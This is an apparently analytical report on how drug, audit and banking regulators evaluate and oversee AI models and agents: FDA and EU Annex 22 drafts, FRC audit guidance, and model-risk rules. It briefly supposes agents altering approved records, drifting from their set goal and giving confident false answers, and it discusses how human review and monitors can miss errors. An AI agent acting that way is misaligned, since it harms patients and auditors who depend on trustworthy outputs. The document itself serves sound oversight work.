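How much the sample protects patients depends on the kind of fault. Suppose the manufacturer measures 20 vials per batch. If a badly adjusted pump underfills the whole batch, the sample will reveal it even if the model misses every vial. If only 1% of the vials are underfilled, the sample has an 18% chance of including at least one. The manufacturer therefore needs strong evidence that the model finds scattered faults, because the sample will usually miss them.

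In the FDA's contrasting example, a drug in development can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed under observation for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use a model to predict each participant's risk from laboratory values and other baseline data, and to send those at low risk home. The model's prediction alone determines who goes home, and a participant wrongly sent home could have the reaction far from proper treatment. The model risk is high because influence and consequence are both high.

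The same definitions give these ratings for the deviation agent:

| Use | Model influence | Decision consequence | Model risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking vials, with sample testing | Low | High | Medium |
| Deciding which trial participants go home | High | High | High |
| Deviation agent, with a person classifying each report from the original records | Low | High | Medium |
| Deviation agent acting alone | High | High | High |

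A manufacturer that has a person review the agent's drafts falls somewhere between the last two rows. The agent's influence falls if the reviewer also checks the pressure log, because she brings in other evidence. If she reads only the draft, she adds almost no evidence, and the agent's influence stays high no matter how many people sign the record. The FDA mentions in a footnote that some risk tools, such as failure mode and effects analysis, also count how easily people can detect a harm. The FDA's own matrix leaves this out, so a quality unit has to measure its reviewers' detection rate separately.

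### What evidence the FDA wants to see

The FDA may ask for a full account of a high-risk model, including the data used to develop it and how its developers trained it, but may ask for very little about some low-risk models. The company should test the finished model on data not used to develop it, such as data from a different trial or different batches. It should also report how accurate the reference answers are and give a confidence interval with every performance figure.

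When a person takes part in the decision, the FDA wants the evaluation to cover how the person and the AI perform together. For a quality unit, this is probably the most important item in the FDA's long list, because it means the reviewers are tested too.

The FDA sets no minimum accuracy or number of test cases. It wants stricter criteria for riskier models, and strongly encourages companies to discuss their plans with the agency early. This flexibility is reasonable because the framework covers everything from animal studies to vial inspection, but it also means that a company could follow all seven steps and still base its report on only six critical deviations. A confidence interval would show how weak that evidence is if the company calculated one for critical deviations alone.

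If the evidence falls short at step 7, the company can add other evidence so that the decision depends less on the model, test more rigorously or add development data, introduce controls, change the modelling approach, or narrow or reject the context of use. A manufacturer whose agent missed contamination could have staff classify every report from the sterile filling area, or limit the agent to packaging reports.

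The FDA also expects manufacturers to keep monitoring a model's performance after testing it, and to decide in advance what will trigger a new test. They should put changes to the model, and manufacturing changes that might affect it, through the plant's normal change management. Depending on how much a change affects performance, they may have to repeat parts of the plan and tell the FDA.

The framework excludes drug discovery. It also excludes operational uses, such as allocating resources or drafting a regulatory submission, as long as they don't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study. This second exclusion probably doesn't cover an agent that classifies deviations, because the classification determines whether anybody investigates a batch. An agent that only scheduled the investigators' meetings would be excluded.

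The guidance was still a draft in autumn 2026. The FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents*, which lists new drug guidance up to 20 October, includes no final version. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA's CDER agenda includes new guidance on digital health technologies*, reports that the agency's drug centre had also planned to issue guidance on AI in manufacturing that year, but the list doesn't include it. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that turnover among the agency's leaders has made the pace of its AI plans uncertain.

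### Europe's draft Annex 22

*Annex 22* is a draft annex on AI to the EU's good manufacturing practice (GMP) guidelines. It would supplement Annex 11, which covers computerised systems. The Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S) and the European Commission published it for comment in July 2025.

It applies to models used in critical applications, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. These models must be static, meaning they don't keep learning during use, and deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output. Generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". A company may use them in non-critical applications if qualified staff are responsible for checking that the output is suitable.

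For the models it does allow, the PIC/S draft is more specific than the American one:

| Subject | What the manufacturer has to do |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Describe the task, the inputs with their common and rare variations, and relevant subgroups such as sites or types of defect. An expert in the process is responsible for the description. |
| Acceptance criteria | Choose the measures and the pass marks before testing. The pass marks must be at least as high as the performance of the process that the model replaces. |
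| Test data | Cover every subgroup with enough cases for adequate statistical confidence, and verify the right answers, for example with several experts. |
| Independence | Keep test data away from the people who develop the model, and record when and how often anyone has used it. |
| Explanation | Record which features of the input led to each result, and review whether they are relevant. |
| Confidence | Log the model's confidence and consider marking very uncertain cases "undecided". |
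| Operation | Control changes, and monitor both performance and whether the inputs still resemble those in the description. |

Under the rule on acceptance criteria, a manufacturer must find out how well its staff perform. Suppose experts re-examine old files and find that the quality unit misses 5% of critical deviations. A replacement model would have to do at least as well, and 59 critical reports without a mistake would show this with 95% confidence. If the staff miss 1%, the model would need about 300 reports without a mistake. The weakness of the rule is that it sets a low standard for the model at a plant with careless staff.

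The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering, an industry body, objected that a direct comparison is sometimes impossible because AI changes the process itself (ISPE, 2025). That is true of some uses, but not of sorting reports into three existing classes.

The PIC/S draft also discourages generated test data and would require full justification for any such data or answers. This is difficult for a plant with 40 critical deviations a year, which may have little choice but to write some test data.

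### Human review as a substitute for testing

Under the PIC/S draft, a manufacturer may test a model less if a person makes the final decision. The manufacturer must then define that person's responsibility, monitor how consistently they perform "like any other manual process", and keep records. Staff may have to review every output, depending on how critical the process is and how thoroughly the manufacturer tested the model.

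Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, thinks that showing a person reviews consistently is the harder half of this exchange, since most teams have much more practice at testing software. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, he describes a European drug company that had built an AI tool very like the deviation agent. The tool read each incident description, asked the person reporting it a few questions and proposed a risk class. The quality team approved every classification.

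A periodic review then compared the company's sites and found that one had only medium and low risk scores. The developers had trained the model on data from a site that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. The model relied on words such as "sterile" and scored events without them low or medium. Some of those events should have been scored high.

Each classification had seemed plausible to the person who approved it, so reviewers caught almost none of these errors. The pattern was visible only across several months of reports. If 5% of a site's events are high risk, the chance of 100 consecutive reports containing none is about 1 in 170. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site whose data it wasn't trained on.

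Several of the draft's other provisions could have exposed the fault earlier. Testing each site as a subgroup would have been the most direct. Reviewing the features behind the results might have shown that the model depended on the word "sterile", and monitoring the inputs might have shown that packaging reports were unlike the training data.

ISPE opposed the possible review of every output, which it thought could discourage companies from using machine learning at all. It proposed automated monitoring that sends unusual results to an expert. This would save much work, but whether it catches errors depends on what the monitor compares. Bhandari's errors looked ordinary one at a time, so a monitor that examined single classifications would probably have missed them, as the reviewers did. A count of classes by site would have found them.

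### Whether to exclude generative models

The case for the exclusion begins with how large language models fail. McGhee (2026), in *Innovation and Regulation*, summarises a talk by Ib Alstrup, the Danish inspector who is rapporteur for the drafting group. Language models can state false information confidently, and tend to answer even when they lack the information to answer correctly. People become less vigilant when they review output that is usually right. An exclusion avoids relying on either the model or the reviewer, but it also gives up whatever the models could do well.

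Alstrup said the group was discussing whether to keep the ban, allow language models in critical work with human oversight, or allow them with technical guardrails, which block or flag unacceptable output. He questioned how effectively people can review large volumes of AI output. This is a fair objection to relying on human oversight in critical work, but it applies equally to non-critical work, where the draft already relies on human review.

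ISPE argued that dividing uses into critical and non-critical is too simple, because risk comes in degrees. It wanted a graduated scale like the FDA's, and pointed out that the draft never defines "direct impact". Without a definition, one manufacturer could call the deviation agent critical because a wrong classification may lead to the release of a contaminated batch, while another could argue that the agent's impact is indirect as long as a person signs off.

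The draft drew about 1,300 public comments, according to the European Medicines Agency's notes of a meeting in February 2026 (EMA, 2026). Industry associations at the meeting asked for a way to use language models in critical applications within a strong risk-based framework. Many respondents also opposed a categorical ban, according to Paris (2026) in *European GMP Regulations*. The responses show how much companies want to use these models, but they are not evidence that the models are safe.

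The requirement for deterministic output is the weakest part of the exclusion. Repeatability helps because an investigator can reproduce a model's mistake by rerunning it, and testing needs only one run per test case. But Bhandari's tool underrated packaging events without any randomness, and a manufacturer can test a model whose output varies by running each test case several times.

A better reason for caution is that a wrong output may do harm before anyone notices it. Alstrup's group was considering this approach, focusing on uses where the impact is high and errors are hard to detect. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the EMA's inspectors' group, told O'Connell (2026) in *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* that the drafters had to decide whether to shift their focus from the type of model to its impact and how a company can reduce the risk.

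A risk-based rule would be harder for inspectors to check than a ban, which only requires them to ask what kind of model a company uses. To judge whether guardrails are adequate, they would have to examine statistics, test design and reviewers' performance, and two inspectors might disagree.

### The 2026 workshop and the state of the draft

EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* lists the questions the agency put to experts at a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. The agency asked how reliably guardrails prevent or detect invented data and wrong recommendations, and what evidence, such as validation data, stress tests and failure analyses, would justify relying on the guardrails. It also asked how guardrails can stay effective when the model behind them changes, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough.

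These questions match what a quality unit needs to know, because they cover the model and the controls around it as one system. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) assigned all six topics on the open first day to speakers from industry associations. Academics and regulators were also invited, but the agenda gave companies that want to use the technology the leading role in presenting answers. The drafting group reviewed the contributions in private on the second day.

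The software vendor Scilife notes that the workshop did not change the text. The EMA said in February that it expected a final annex by the end of 2026, but on 4 November Pharmaceutical Online still described it as a consultation draft. A European manufacturer therefore has no final AI annex to follow, although the existing Annex 11 still applies to its computerised systems. A manufacturer that planned on the draft's ban being lifted would be relying on wording that the drafters hadn't published.

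Guidance for other stages of a medicine's life will take longer. In its notes of a June meeting, EMA (2026) gives 2027 as the target for guidance on AI in clinical development. It expects to consult in spring 2027 on guidance for pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of side effects.

### Software assurance, GAMP and the shared principles

The FDA's guidance on computer software assurance, finalized in September 2025, is for makers of medical devices, though drug manufacturers can apply its reasoning. It covers software that companies use in production or in their quality systems. The company identifies each software function's purpose and whether a failure could foreseeably endanger someone. It tests functions that pose this risk more rigorously, often with detailed scripts that set the steps and expected results in advance. For other functions, testers can explore the software without a script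 and keep a short record.

For a deviation agent, this approach would put most of the testing effort into the function that assigns the class, and much less into the one that formats the report. It adds evidence that the surrounding software works, including the check that sends a notice when the agent chooses "critical", but it doesn't provide a way to estimate how often a language model will choose the wrong class.

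ISPE's GAMP guide on AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary industry manual. GAMP stands for Good Automated Manufacturing Practice, a widely used approach to validating computerised systems. The AI guide covers a system from the first idea to retirement. It adds evidence about where the data came from, why the developers chose one version of a model over another, what the company checked about its supplier, and how well the system kept performing in use. An inspector can use these records to trace a fault. But a poor model can have complete records, so they don't replace testing the model for errors.

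The EMA and the FDA also agreed ten principles of good AI practice in January 2026. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* presents them as principles companies "can consider", so they are not test requirements. According to Pharmapractice's *Регуляторы США и ЕС согласовали правила применения ИИ в разработке лекарств*, the principles cover the whole life of a medicine and make the amount of validation and oversight depend on the context of use. Companies should be able to trace their data sources and should periodically reassess their models as data and conditions change.

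One of the ten principles is that performance assessment should cover the complete system, including how people interact with the AI. A company that submits only the model's accuracy would therefore omit evidence expected in both Europe and the United States. The principles give no figures or methods for assessing the complete system.

### An accepted case: AIM-NASH

Regulators have accepted at least one AI tool for a difficult judgement in drug trials. AIM-NASH, from the American company PathAI, scores liver biopsies from patients with MASH, a disease in which fat and inflammation damage the liver. Trials of new treatments depend on comparing biopsies, but pathologists often score the same sample differently, which makes it harder to tell whether a drug works.

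In March 2025 the EMA accepted the tool for use in trials, and the FDA followed in December. This procedure, called qualification, lets any company use the tool for the stated purpose without justifying it again each time.

PathAI trained AIM-NASH on more than 100,000 annotations from 59 pathologists, who had assessed over 5,000 biopsies from nine large clinical trials. The evidence for relying on the model came from comparing one expert pathologist using it with the usual standard in trials, a consensus of three pathologists. The EMA concluded that readings by the single pathologist using AIM-NASH varied less than readings under that standard.

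Less variation could mean that everyone repeats the same mistake, so accuracy matters too. In PathAI's validation work, experts using the tool were more accurate than experts without it at scoring inflammation and ballooning, a swelling of damaged liver cells. For fat and scarring, their accuracy was not worse by more than a margin set in advance. The average of the four scores would have hidden this difference.

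The pathologist still examines the biopsy, can reject the tool's score and, as the software company IntuitionLabs notes, remains responsible for the final interpretation. A wrong score may sway a pathologist, as sometimes happened with experts estimating tumour cells. But PathAI measured the readings pathologists gave while using the tool, so any wrong scores they accepted counted against the result. This is what the FDA means by evaluating the person and the AI together, and it is stronger evidence than the model's accuracy alone plus a promise that a person will review its output.

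AIM-NASH also had advantages that the deviation agent lacks. It does one narrow task on one kind of image and gives scores on established scales. The EMA qualified a locked version, and a major change to that version may require a new qualification. A plant with 40 critical deviations a year can't match AIM-NASH's supply of expert-labelled cases, and it usually can't lock a model it rents.

### How well these methods fit agents

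Context of use, a comparison with the existing process, and tests of the person and the AI together suit agents well because they depend on the task and its consequences much more than on whether the software is a small classifier or a large language model. Other parts of the frameworks need more adaptation.

*Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) identifies three conflicts between Annex 22's requirements and language models. A manufacturer doesn't know what text the developer used for training, so it can't easily prove that the test data is new to the model. The reasons a model gives are after-the-fact explanations. Its probabilities do not measure whether a statement is true.

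The first conflict is the easiest to work around, because the PIC/S draft allows a manufacturer to collect test data after training ends. If the manufacturer uses deviation reports written after the model's release, those reports can't be in that version's training data.

To explain results, the draft suggests tools that estimate how much each input feature contributed. These are useful for a model that takes a limited set of measurements, but much less useful for an agent that reads ten documents and decides which to open next. The quality unit could instead change one fact in a report and see whether the agent's classification changes. If the unit changes the location of a pressure failure from the washing area to the sterile filling area and the agent still answers "minor", the agent has probably ignored the location. This test shows only part of what the agent considered, but it doesn't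 rely on the agent's account of itself.

Organisations need to test confidence thresholds separately before using them to choose which cases a person sees, because stated confidence was a poor guide to errors in some of the agents that Rabanser and colleagues studied.

Change control has to cover an agent's instructions and tools as well as its model, which a supplier may change without involving the plant. McGhee reports a case from Alstrup's talk in which a large drug company accepted a cloud vendor's assurances about an important system that nobody had validated. The vendor then refused to deal with the auditors, and a product's approval was delayed by four months. A plant that can't find out when its agent's model changes is similarly dependent on its supplier.

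The largest gap is that both frameworks were designed to assess outputs. A model that checks vials returns a result, whereas an agent may also open files, edit records and send messages before it returns anything. Two runs can classify a vial correctly even though one of them also altered an approved record. The manufacturer therefore needs evidence of what the agent did as well as what it returned. Confidence scores and lists of contributing features don't provide this evidence, so it needs to come from logs of whole runs and tests of whether the agent's permissions are enforced.

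The FDA's newest thinking on this is in an August 2026 discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The paper also raises questions about agents. One possible approach it describes is a competency assessment, loosely modelled on how physicians train and qualify (FDA, 2026). A device would first be tested on benchmarks, and its performance would then be confirmed in clinical use.

A quality unit could treat an agent in much the same way, testing it on archived reports and then supervising its work on live ones. The comparison with a physician has limits, though. Unlike a newly qualified doctor, an agent may be running on a different model the following month. If eight plants used the same agent, a blind spot in it would also affect all of them, whereas a doctor's affects only her own patients.

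## Guidance for financial audit

Financial auditors had rules for relying on other people's checks long before AI agents existed. An auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts are free of material misstatement, meaning an error or fraud large enough to matter to the people who use the accounts. Auditors can look for misstatements directly through substantive procedures, such as comparing recorded sales with signed contracts. They can do less of this work if they rely on the company's own controls, which should already have prevented or corrected the errors.

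### Testing that a control worked

In the UK, the rules for relying on controls are in the FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 330 (Revised July 2017)* (2022), usually called ISA 330. An auditor who plans to rely on a control has to test whether it operated effectively during the period she is auditing, even if its design is sound.

Suppose a company's clerks compare every supplier's invoice with the delivery record before paying it. This control is well designed if a clerk who followed the instructions would catch an invoice for goods that never arrived. It has operating effectiveness if the clerks made the comparison properly throughout the year. The auditor has to establish who applied the control, how they applied it at different times, and how consistently. Asking the clerks is not enough. Watching them shows only what they do while she is in the room, so repeating some of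 the comparisons herself may give her more assurance. She needs more persuasive evidence the more she intends to rely on the control.

If the auditor checks payments directly and finds no misstatement, under ISA 330 she can't count that as evidence that the control works. This is right, because there may have been no errors for the control to catch. Similarly, if a quality unit's reviewers seldom correct the deviation agent, the unit can't take that as evidence that their review works.

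An auditor can reuse evidence about a control from earlier audits, but she must first find out whether the control has changed. She must test it again this year if it has changed in a way that matters, or if it addresses a risk she has classed as significant. Otherwise, she must test it at least once every three audits, and she must test some controls every year so that they don't all go two years without a test.

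ISA 330 allows for some control failures, because staff leave, get busy or make mistakes. An auditor who finds a failure has to ask what happened and what the consequences might be. She then decides whether her tests still justify relying on the control, or whether she needs to run more tests or look for misstatements directly. If she tested 60 payments and the clerks had checked them all, she could rule out a failure rate above about 5% with 95% confidence. A single unchecked payment would raise that bound to nearly 8%. Whether 8% is tolerable depends on how much direct checking she had planned to drop.

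Once an auditor has established that an automated control works, she can normally expect it to keep working until somebody changes the program or its data, so she may not need to test more cases. This is reasonable for a program that compares two numbers, but much less so for an agent built on a language model, which may treat two identical invoices differently and whose supplier may update the model. An auditor whose client uses such an agent as a control would do better to test it as she would a clerk, on many cases spread over the year, and also to check whether it has changed.

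### Three risks in an audit firm's own tools

Audit firms use AI themselves. On 30 March 2026 the FRC published guidance for the central teams that build a firm's generative and agentic AI tools and write its audit methodology. In *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), the FRC describes the guidance as the first of its kind from any audit regulator and says it is meant to codify good practice rather than respond to known failures.

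The FRC divides the risks to audit quality into three kinds. The output may be deficient because the model invents, omits or distorts something, reasons badly or contradicts itself. The auditor may also have given the tool faulty material, such as last year's memo with facts that are no longer true. In an agent, small errors can grow as one step feeds the next. An agent on a long job may also repeatedly compress its instructions to save space and end up pursuing a slightly different goal from the one the auditor set.

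Auditors can still misuse good output. In one of the FRC's examples, a tool checks contracts for leases and summarises the relevant sections. The auditor mistakes this for a summary of the whole contract, so she never looks for other obligations that belong in the accounts.

The third risk is that the firm's methodology doesn't comply with auditing standards, even when the tool works and staff use it as instructed. An AI tool might examine all 50,000 of a client's transactions where an auditor would have tested 50, but provide less evidence about each one. The FRC accepts that the two kinds of evidence may be impossible to compare numerically. It doesn't require them to be equally persuasive, provided the methodology doesn't overstate what the tool has shown.

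Against deficient output, the FRC sets out four kinds of mitigation. None of them is enough alone:

| Mitigation | What a firm might do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| System design and development | Split the task into steps, make the model cite its sources, limit its permissions, control updates | How often the finished tool is wrong |
| Certification | Test the tool for a particular use, including unusual cases and known weaknesses | How audit teams will use it |
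| Staff education and governance | Train staff, restrict when they may use the tool, write the prompts centrally | Whether staff follow the training |
| Human review and oversight | Have a competent person check the output, or approve certain steps | How many errors that person misses |

Training and explanations in the output also help to prevent misuse. The FRC suggests showing the model's chain of thought and references to the information it considered. The references are more useful because an auditor can open them.

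### Appropriate confidence

The guidance centres on "appropriate confidence" in the quality of an output. For each use of a tool, a firm decides how much confidence it needs and how to get it, depending on what the auditor will do with the output. For example, a list of topics to ask the finance director about can contain mistakes that would be unacceptable in a calculation that goes straight into the audit evidence.

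The four mitigations can partly replace each other. If a tool does consistently well in testing and staff know how to use it, the FRC accepts that they may review its output less extensively. If auditors write their own prompts, central testing is a weaker guide to how the tool will perform, and they may need to review its output more extensively. This resembles the trade-off between an agent's error rate and the detection rate of the people checking it. The FRC warns about automation bias and advises tighter rules where reviewers may not reliably spot errors, but it describes no step in which a firm measures how many errors its reviewers catch. A firm could therefore reduce its testing because it relies on review, without knowing how effective that review is.

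### Certifying a tool for one use

UK audit firms must have a quality management system that gives reasonable assurance that their work meets professional standards. Many therefore certify technology before their teams use it. The FRC treats certification as covering a tool for a particular use, so a model certified for summarising minutes is not automatically certified for choosing contracts. A firm may define a use broadly, which means fewer certifications but more work for each.

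Certification can include examining the tool's inputs and structure, but audit firms usually can't see what a language model was trained on and often can't see how bought components work. The FRC doesn't regard this as a reason to reject such models or components, though the lack of visibility makes testing the output more important. Tests may cover ordinary cases, edge cases, a wide range of other cases (because it is hard to predict where a model will do badly) and known problems such as overconfidence. Outside assurance can help, though the firm may still test the tool for its own use.

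A firm may choose to recertify a tool when:

- an update to a component or input materially alters its performance
- staff will use it for a materially different purpose
- performance problems appear
- auditing standards, regulatory guidance or internal policies change
- a certain amount of time has passed

The FRC's guidance on recertification is looser than ISA 330, which allows at most three years between tests of an unchanged control. The FRC sets no maximum for an AI tool and leaves recertification to the firm, even after a material update. An auditor could not treat a client's control that way and still rely on it.

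Before full certification, a firm can release a tool to a few teams for feedback. The FRC warns that output may be worse at this stage, because the training and prompt library may not be ready. Teams therefore often also carry out the full conventional procedure, which amounts to parallel running.

### Board minutes: the auditor still reads them

In the first of the FRC's two worked examples, a hypothetical firm wants to summarise board minutes. Auditors read such minutes for signs of where a company's accounts might go wrong, such as a dispute with a large customer.

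The tool divides the minutes into numbered passages. It summarises each meeting, looks across all the meetings for themes that no single set of minutes would reveal, and then combines the two. Specialists write the prompts, which instruct the model to include a matter when in doubt and to cite the passage behind every statement. The firm tests the tool on minutes from companies of different sizes and sectors, and doesn't demand perfect accuracy.

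The auditor then has to read the minutes herself to confirm that the summary is complete and accurate. Where the summary conflicts with what she knew about the company, or affects her assessment of risk, she studies the cited passages more closely.

The FRC explains why the firm still had auditors read the minutes. A more complex system might in theory have produced summaries good enough to replace that reading, but the firm was very unsure whether current models could do this consistently. It judged that a simple tool plus a human reader was a more efficient way to get the confidence it needed. Because auditors would still read the original, the firm could also certify the tool with more flaws than it would otherwise have accepted.

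So the firm relies very little on the tool. It may draw the auditor's attention to something she would have missed, but it saves her little reading. In this example she could read either the minutes or the summary first, but starting with the minutes would be a stronger check on omissions.

### Contract review: nobody checks each choice

In the second example, the hypothetical firm relies much more on AI agents. When auditors check revenue, they usually test a sample of contracts, often chosen for risk. The firm wants a better way to choose the contracts.

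A language model extracts contract wording that may indicate a risk. Some indicators are unambiguous, such as a refund clause or an unusually long term. Others need judgement, such as whether the seller has promised one thing or several separate things, and the model evaluates those in a second step. Ordinary software then turns the indicators into a score, and the auditor tests every contract that scores above a threshold. She checks whether the overall result fits what she knows about the company, but doesn't review the tool's classification of each contract. The model is supposed to flag uncertain cases for help.

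To decide how good the tool must be, the firm starts with the assurance it wants about revenue, then considers how much its other procedures provide and how thoroughly auditors will test the selected contracts. The tool's selection must provide the remaining assurance. If the firm isn't confident enough in the selection, it can lower the threshold so that its auditors test more contracts.

The FRC reasons that, because no person reviews each contract, the tool's performance in certification is a good proxy for its performance in use. This is partly right, since there is no reviewer whose behaviour could differ from the test, but the client's contracts must also resemble the test contracts. The firm uses deliberately ambiguous contracts to test whether the tool requests help. This safeguard is weaker than it looks, because a model that confidently misreads a clause won't trigger a request.

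Contracts below the threshold are the main difficulty. Suppose a client has 500 contracts, 20 of them with misstated revenue, and the auditor tests 50. The 50 largest might include 8 of the 20. If the tool's selection includes 14, it is clearly better, even though it misses 6. But the auditor doesn't know about those 6, and because the tool chose the 50 for their risk, the test results provide little evidence about the other 450. The FRC wants auditors to stay alert, while testing the selected contracts, for signs that the rest are riskier than expected. Testing a random sample of the rest would provide better evidence. A random sample of 50 would have only an even chance of including any of the 6, but if the tool had misread a common clause and left 30 misstated contracts among the 450, a sample of that size would have a 97% chance of including at least one.

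### Accepting more deficient output for a better audit

The contract example fits a more general argument by the FRC. An audit is meant to reduce audit risk, the risk of giving the wrong opinion on the accounts, to an acceptably low level. If an AI procedure would reduce that risk much more than the alternatives when it works, a firm may reasonably accept a higher chance that it fails, as long as the expected audit risk is still lower.

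An AI tool that sometimes fails can still find far more misstatements than the conventional procedure. Suppose the conventional procedure finds a certain kind of material misstatement in 60% of the accounts that contain it. An AI procedure finds it 90% of the time when its output is sound, but in one audit in ten the output is deficient and it finds nothing. The AI procedure still finds 81% of the misstatements overall, and its output would have to be deficient in a third of audits before the conventional procedure was as good. A rule that banned any tool with a 10% failure rate would therefore make these audits worse.

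The same arithmetic shows how the benefit can disappear. Suppose the firm also has a second procedure that finds half of what the first one misses, so the two conventional procedures together find 80%. If the firm adopts the tool and drops the second procedure because the tool is so good, it finds 81%, which is hardly an improvement. If the tool's output is deficient in 15% of audits instead of 10%, the figure falls to 76.5%, which is worse than before.

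The argument is sound, but a firm can use it honestly only if it has estimated how well the old procedure works, how well the tool works, how often the tool fails and which other checks will remain. Few firms are likely to know how well their old procedure works. Expected risk is also an average, so it does not show whether many audits could be weakened at once. The FRC's hypothetical firm plans to use its minutes tool across its whole UK practice, where one badly written prompt could affect hundreds of audits.

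### Professional judgement without numbers

The FRC does not set a minimum accuracy for tools, a number of test cases or a limit on deficient outputs. It leaves the tolerance for errors to professional judgement, partly because tests of a language model's output are often qualitative. It also notes that audits provide reasonable, not absolute, assurance.

There is a good case for not setting a single pass mark, since 95% would be needlessly strict for a summary that the auditor checks against the original and might be far too lax for a tool whose output nobody checks. But without any numbers, two firms could test the same tool for the same use, find that it misses 5% of risky clauses, and reach opposite decisions. Both could describe their confidence as appropriate, and an inspector would have trouble showing that either was wrong.

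Practitioners' published responses have mostly been about other gaps. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, published some of them in *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026). In it, Daniel Clark, who chairs ICAEW's Technology Faculty Board, welcomes the three categories of risk as a starting point but was disappointed to find automation bias "buried in just a single paragraph". The guidance also mentions it in several other places, but always briefly. Clark also wanted advice on what to ask vendors, since most AI in audit comes as a feature of an existing product. Ian Pay, ICAEW's head of data analytics and tech, thinks the guidance has too little for smaller firms, which lack teams of technology and methodology specialists.

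These two criticisms make the missing numbers a more serious problem. A large firm can develop its own sense of what is tolerable by testing many tools on many clients, but a six-partner firm that rents an audit package has only the vendor's figures and nothing from the regulator to compare them with.

Konrad Bukowski-Kruszyna of the audit firm RSM UK, who was in the working group that contributed to the guidance, told ICAEW that nobody can guarantee the right output every time because the possible inputs are too varied. That is a good reason not to demand perfection, but a firm can still set a limit on errors. An audit firm could choose its own pass mark for the contract tool before testing it, as Europe's draft Annex 22 would require of drug manufacturers. If it decided that the tool may miss at most 1% of refund clauses, finding no misses in about 300 contracts with such clauses would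 give it 95% confidence that the tool meets this limit. The firm would still decide what miss rate is acceptable, but an inspector could see what it had decided.

### International and American standard-setters

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose standards are the basis for the UK's, is revising ISA 330 and two related standards. It published drafts in August 2026 and is taking comments until 15 December. IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) explains that the board prefers principles to rules about particular technologies because technology changes quickly. The IAASB (2026) aims to finish the standards in the last quarter of 2027, and they would apply about 18 months later.

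The drafts could lead auditors to rely more on controls. At present, an auditor has to do some substantive procedures on every material class of transactions, however low the risk seems. AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a summary by Australia's auditing standards board, explains that the IAASB would remove this requirement. In narrow circumstances, an auditor could respond to a risk by testing controls alone, provided that it is not a significant risk or near the top of the risk scale, and that the controls reduce it to an acceptably low level. The auditor would not test the figures directly in those cases, so a mistaken belief that a control works would do more damage. The drafts also include new material on how emerging technologies may affect the consistency of automated controls, which auditors cannot assume when those controls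 use language models.

The IAASB has chosen guides instead of binding rules for audit firms' own tools. At roundtables with 243 participants, the IAASB (2026) heard that its quality management standards still worked but that firms needed more practical clarity. Accounting Today's *IAASB to pursue non-authoritative guidance for AI* adds that participants were concerned about how to judge whether a tool is fit for purpose, and that firms vary widely in their use of methods such as tiered certification. The first of four guides covers definitions, responsibilities and risk assessment, and Grant Thornton Malta's *AI And Technology In Audit* (2026) dates it to November. According to the IAASB's *Technology and the Future of Audit and Assurance*, guides on quality management before deployment, on use and oversight, and on monitoring should follow between January and August 2027, and none will add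 requirements. Until then, the UK guidance gives more detail on how a firm might certify a tool.

The United States is at an earlier stage. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for audits of American public companies, is not preparing an AI standard. The PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* lists data and technology as a research project. The board's staff also plan guidance on the use of "super intelligence", as US authorities now call AI, by auditors and in companies' financial reporting. Going Concern's *Firms (and Some Guy Obsessed With China) Have Weighed in* reports that PwC, one of the four largest audit firms, had asked the board to make AI its "foremost priority" and to issue guidance in the short term.

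Para's *SEC'den yapay zeka uyarısı* (2026) reports an early December statement by the chief accountant's office of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator. Most companies use AI in financial reporting for tasks such as accounting research and document review, but some have already begun to build it into closing the books, consolidating group accounts and internal controls. The office holds that management can't pass its responsibility for the accounts to a technology supplier. An auditor who wants to rely on one of these agents as a control will need the company's records of how the agent operated throughout the year.

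## Rules for banks and securities firms

Banks have long let software make decisions that nobody checks individually, such as who gets a credit card. Since 2011, US regulators have had guidance on how a bank can tell whether the statistical models behind such decisions can be relied on. Only part of that guidance works for an AI agent, as the review of money-laundering alerts shows.

A bank's monitoring software raises an alert when transactions match a suspicious pattern, such as repeated cash deposits just under $10,000, the amount above which US banks must report them. An analyst reads the account history and either closes the alert as harmless or escalates it to an investigator. If the investigator also finds the activity suspicious, the bank reports it to the US Treasury. Most alerts are harmless, so banks would like AI agents to close those.

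Suppose an agent at a bank reviews 20,000 alerts a year. It closes 19,000 and escalates 1,000, and investigators find that 700 of the escalated alerts are suspicious.

### Model risk management since 2011

Model risk is the risk of loss or bad decisions from a model that is wrong or misused. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on managing it in April 2011, usually called SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the guidance in 2017. The three agencies replaced it in April 2026, but the new version keeps the three traditional parts of validation (conceptual soundness, continuing monitoring and outcomes analysis), according to Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management*.

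A model is conceptually sound if its design makes sense for its purpose. A validator can ask the developers of a loan model why they included income and what data they used. A bank that rents a language model can't get such answers about the model itself, but it can examine what its own staff added, such as the agent's instructions, tools and escalation rules. The 2026 version of the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* accepts that comparing a model with other models may be more practical than evaluating its theory. For the alert agent, the validator could compare its results with those of a second system or a team of analysts on the same alerts.

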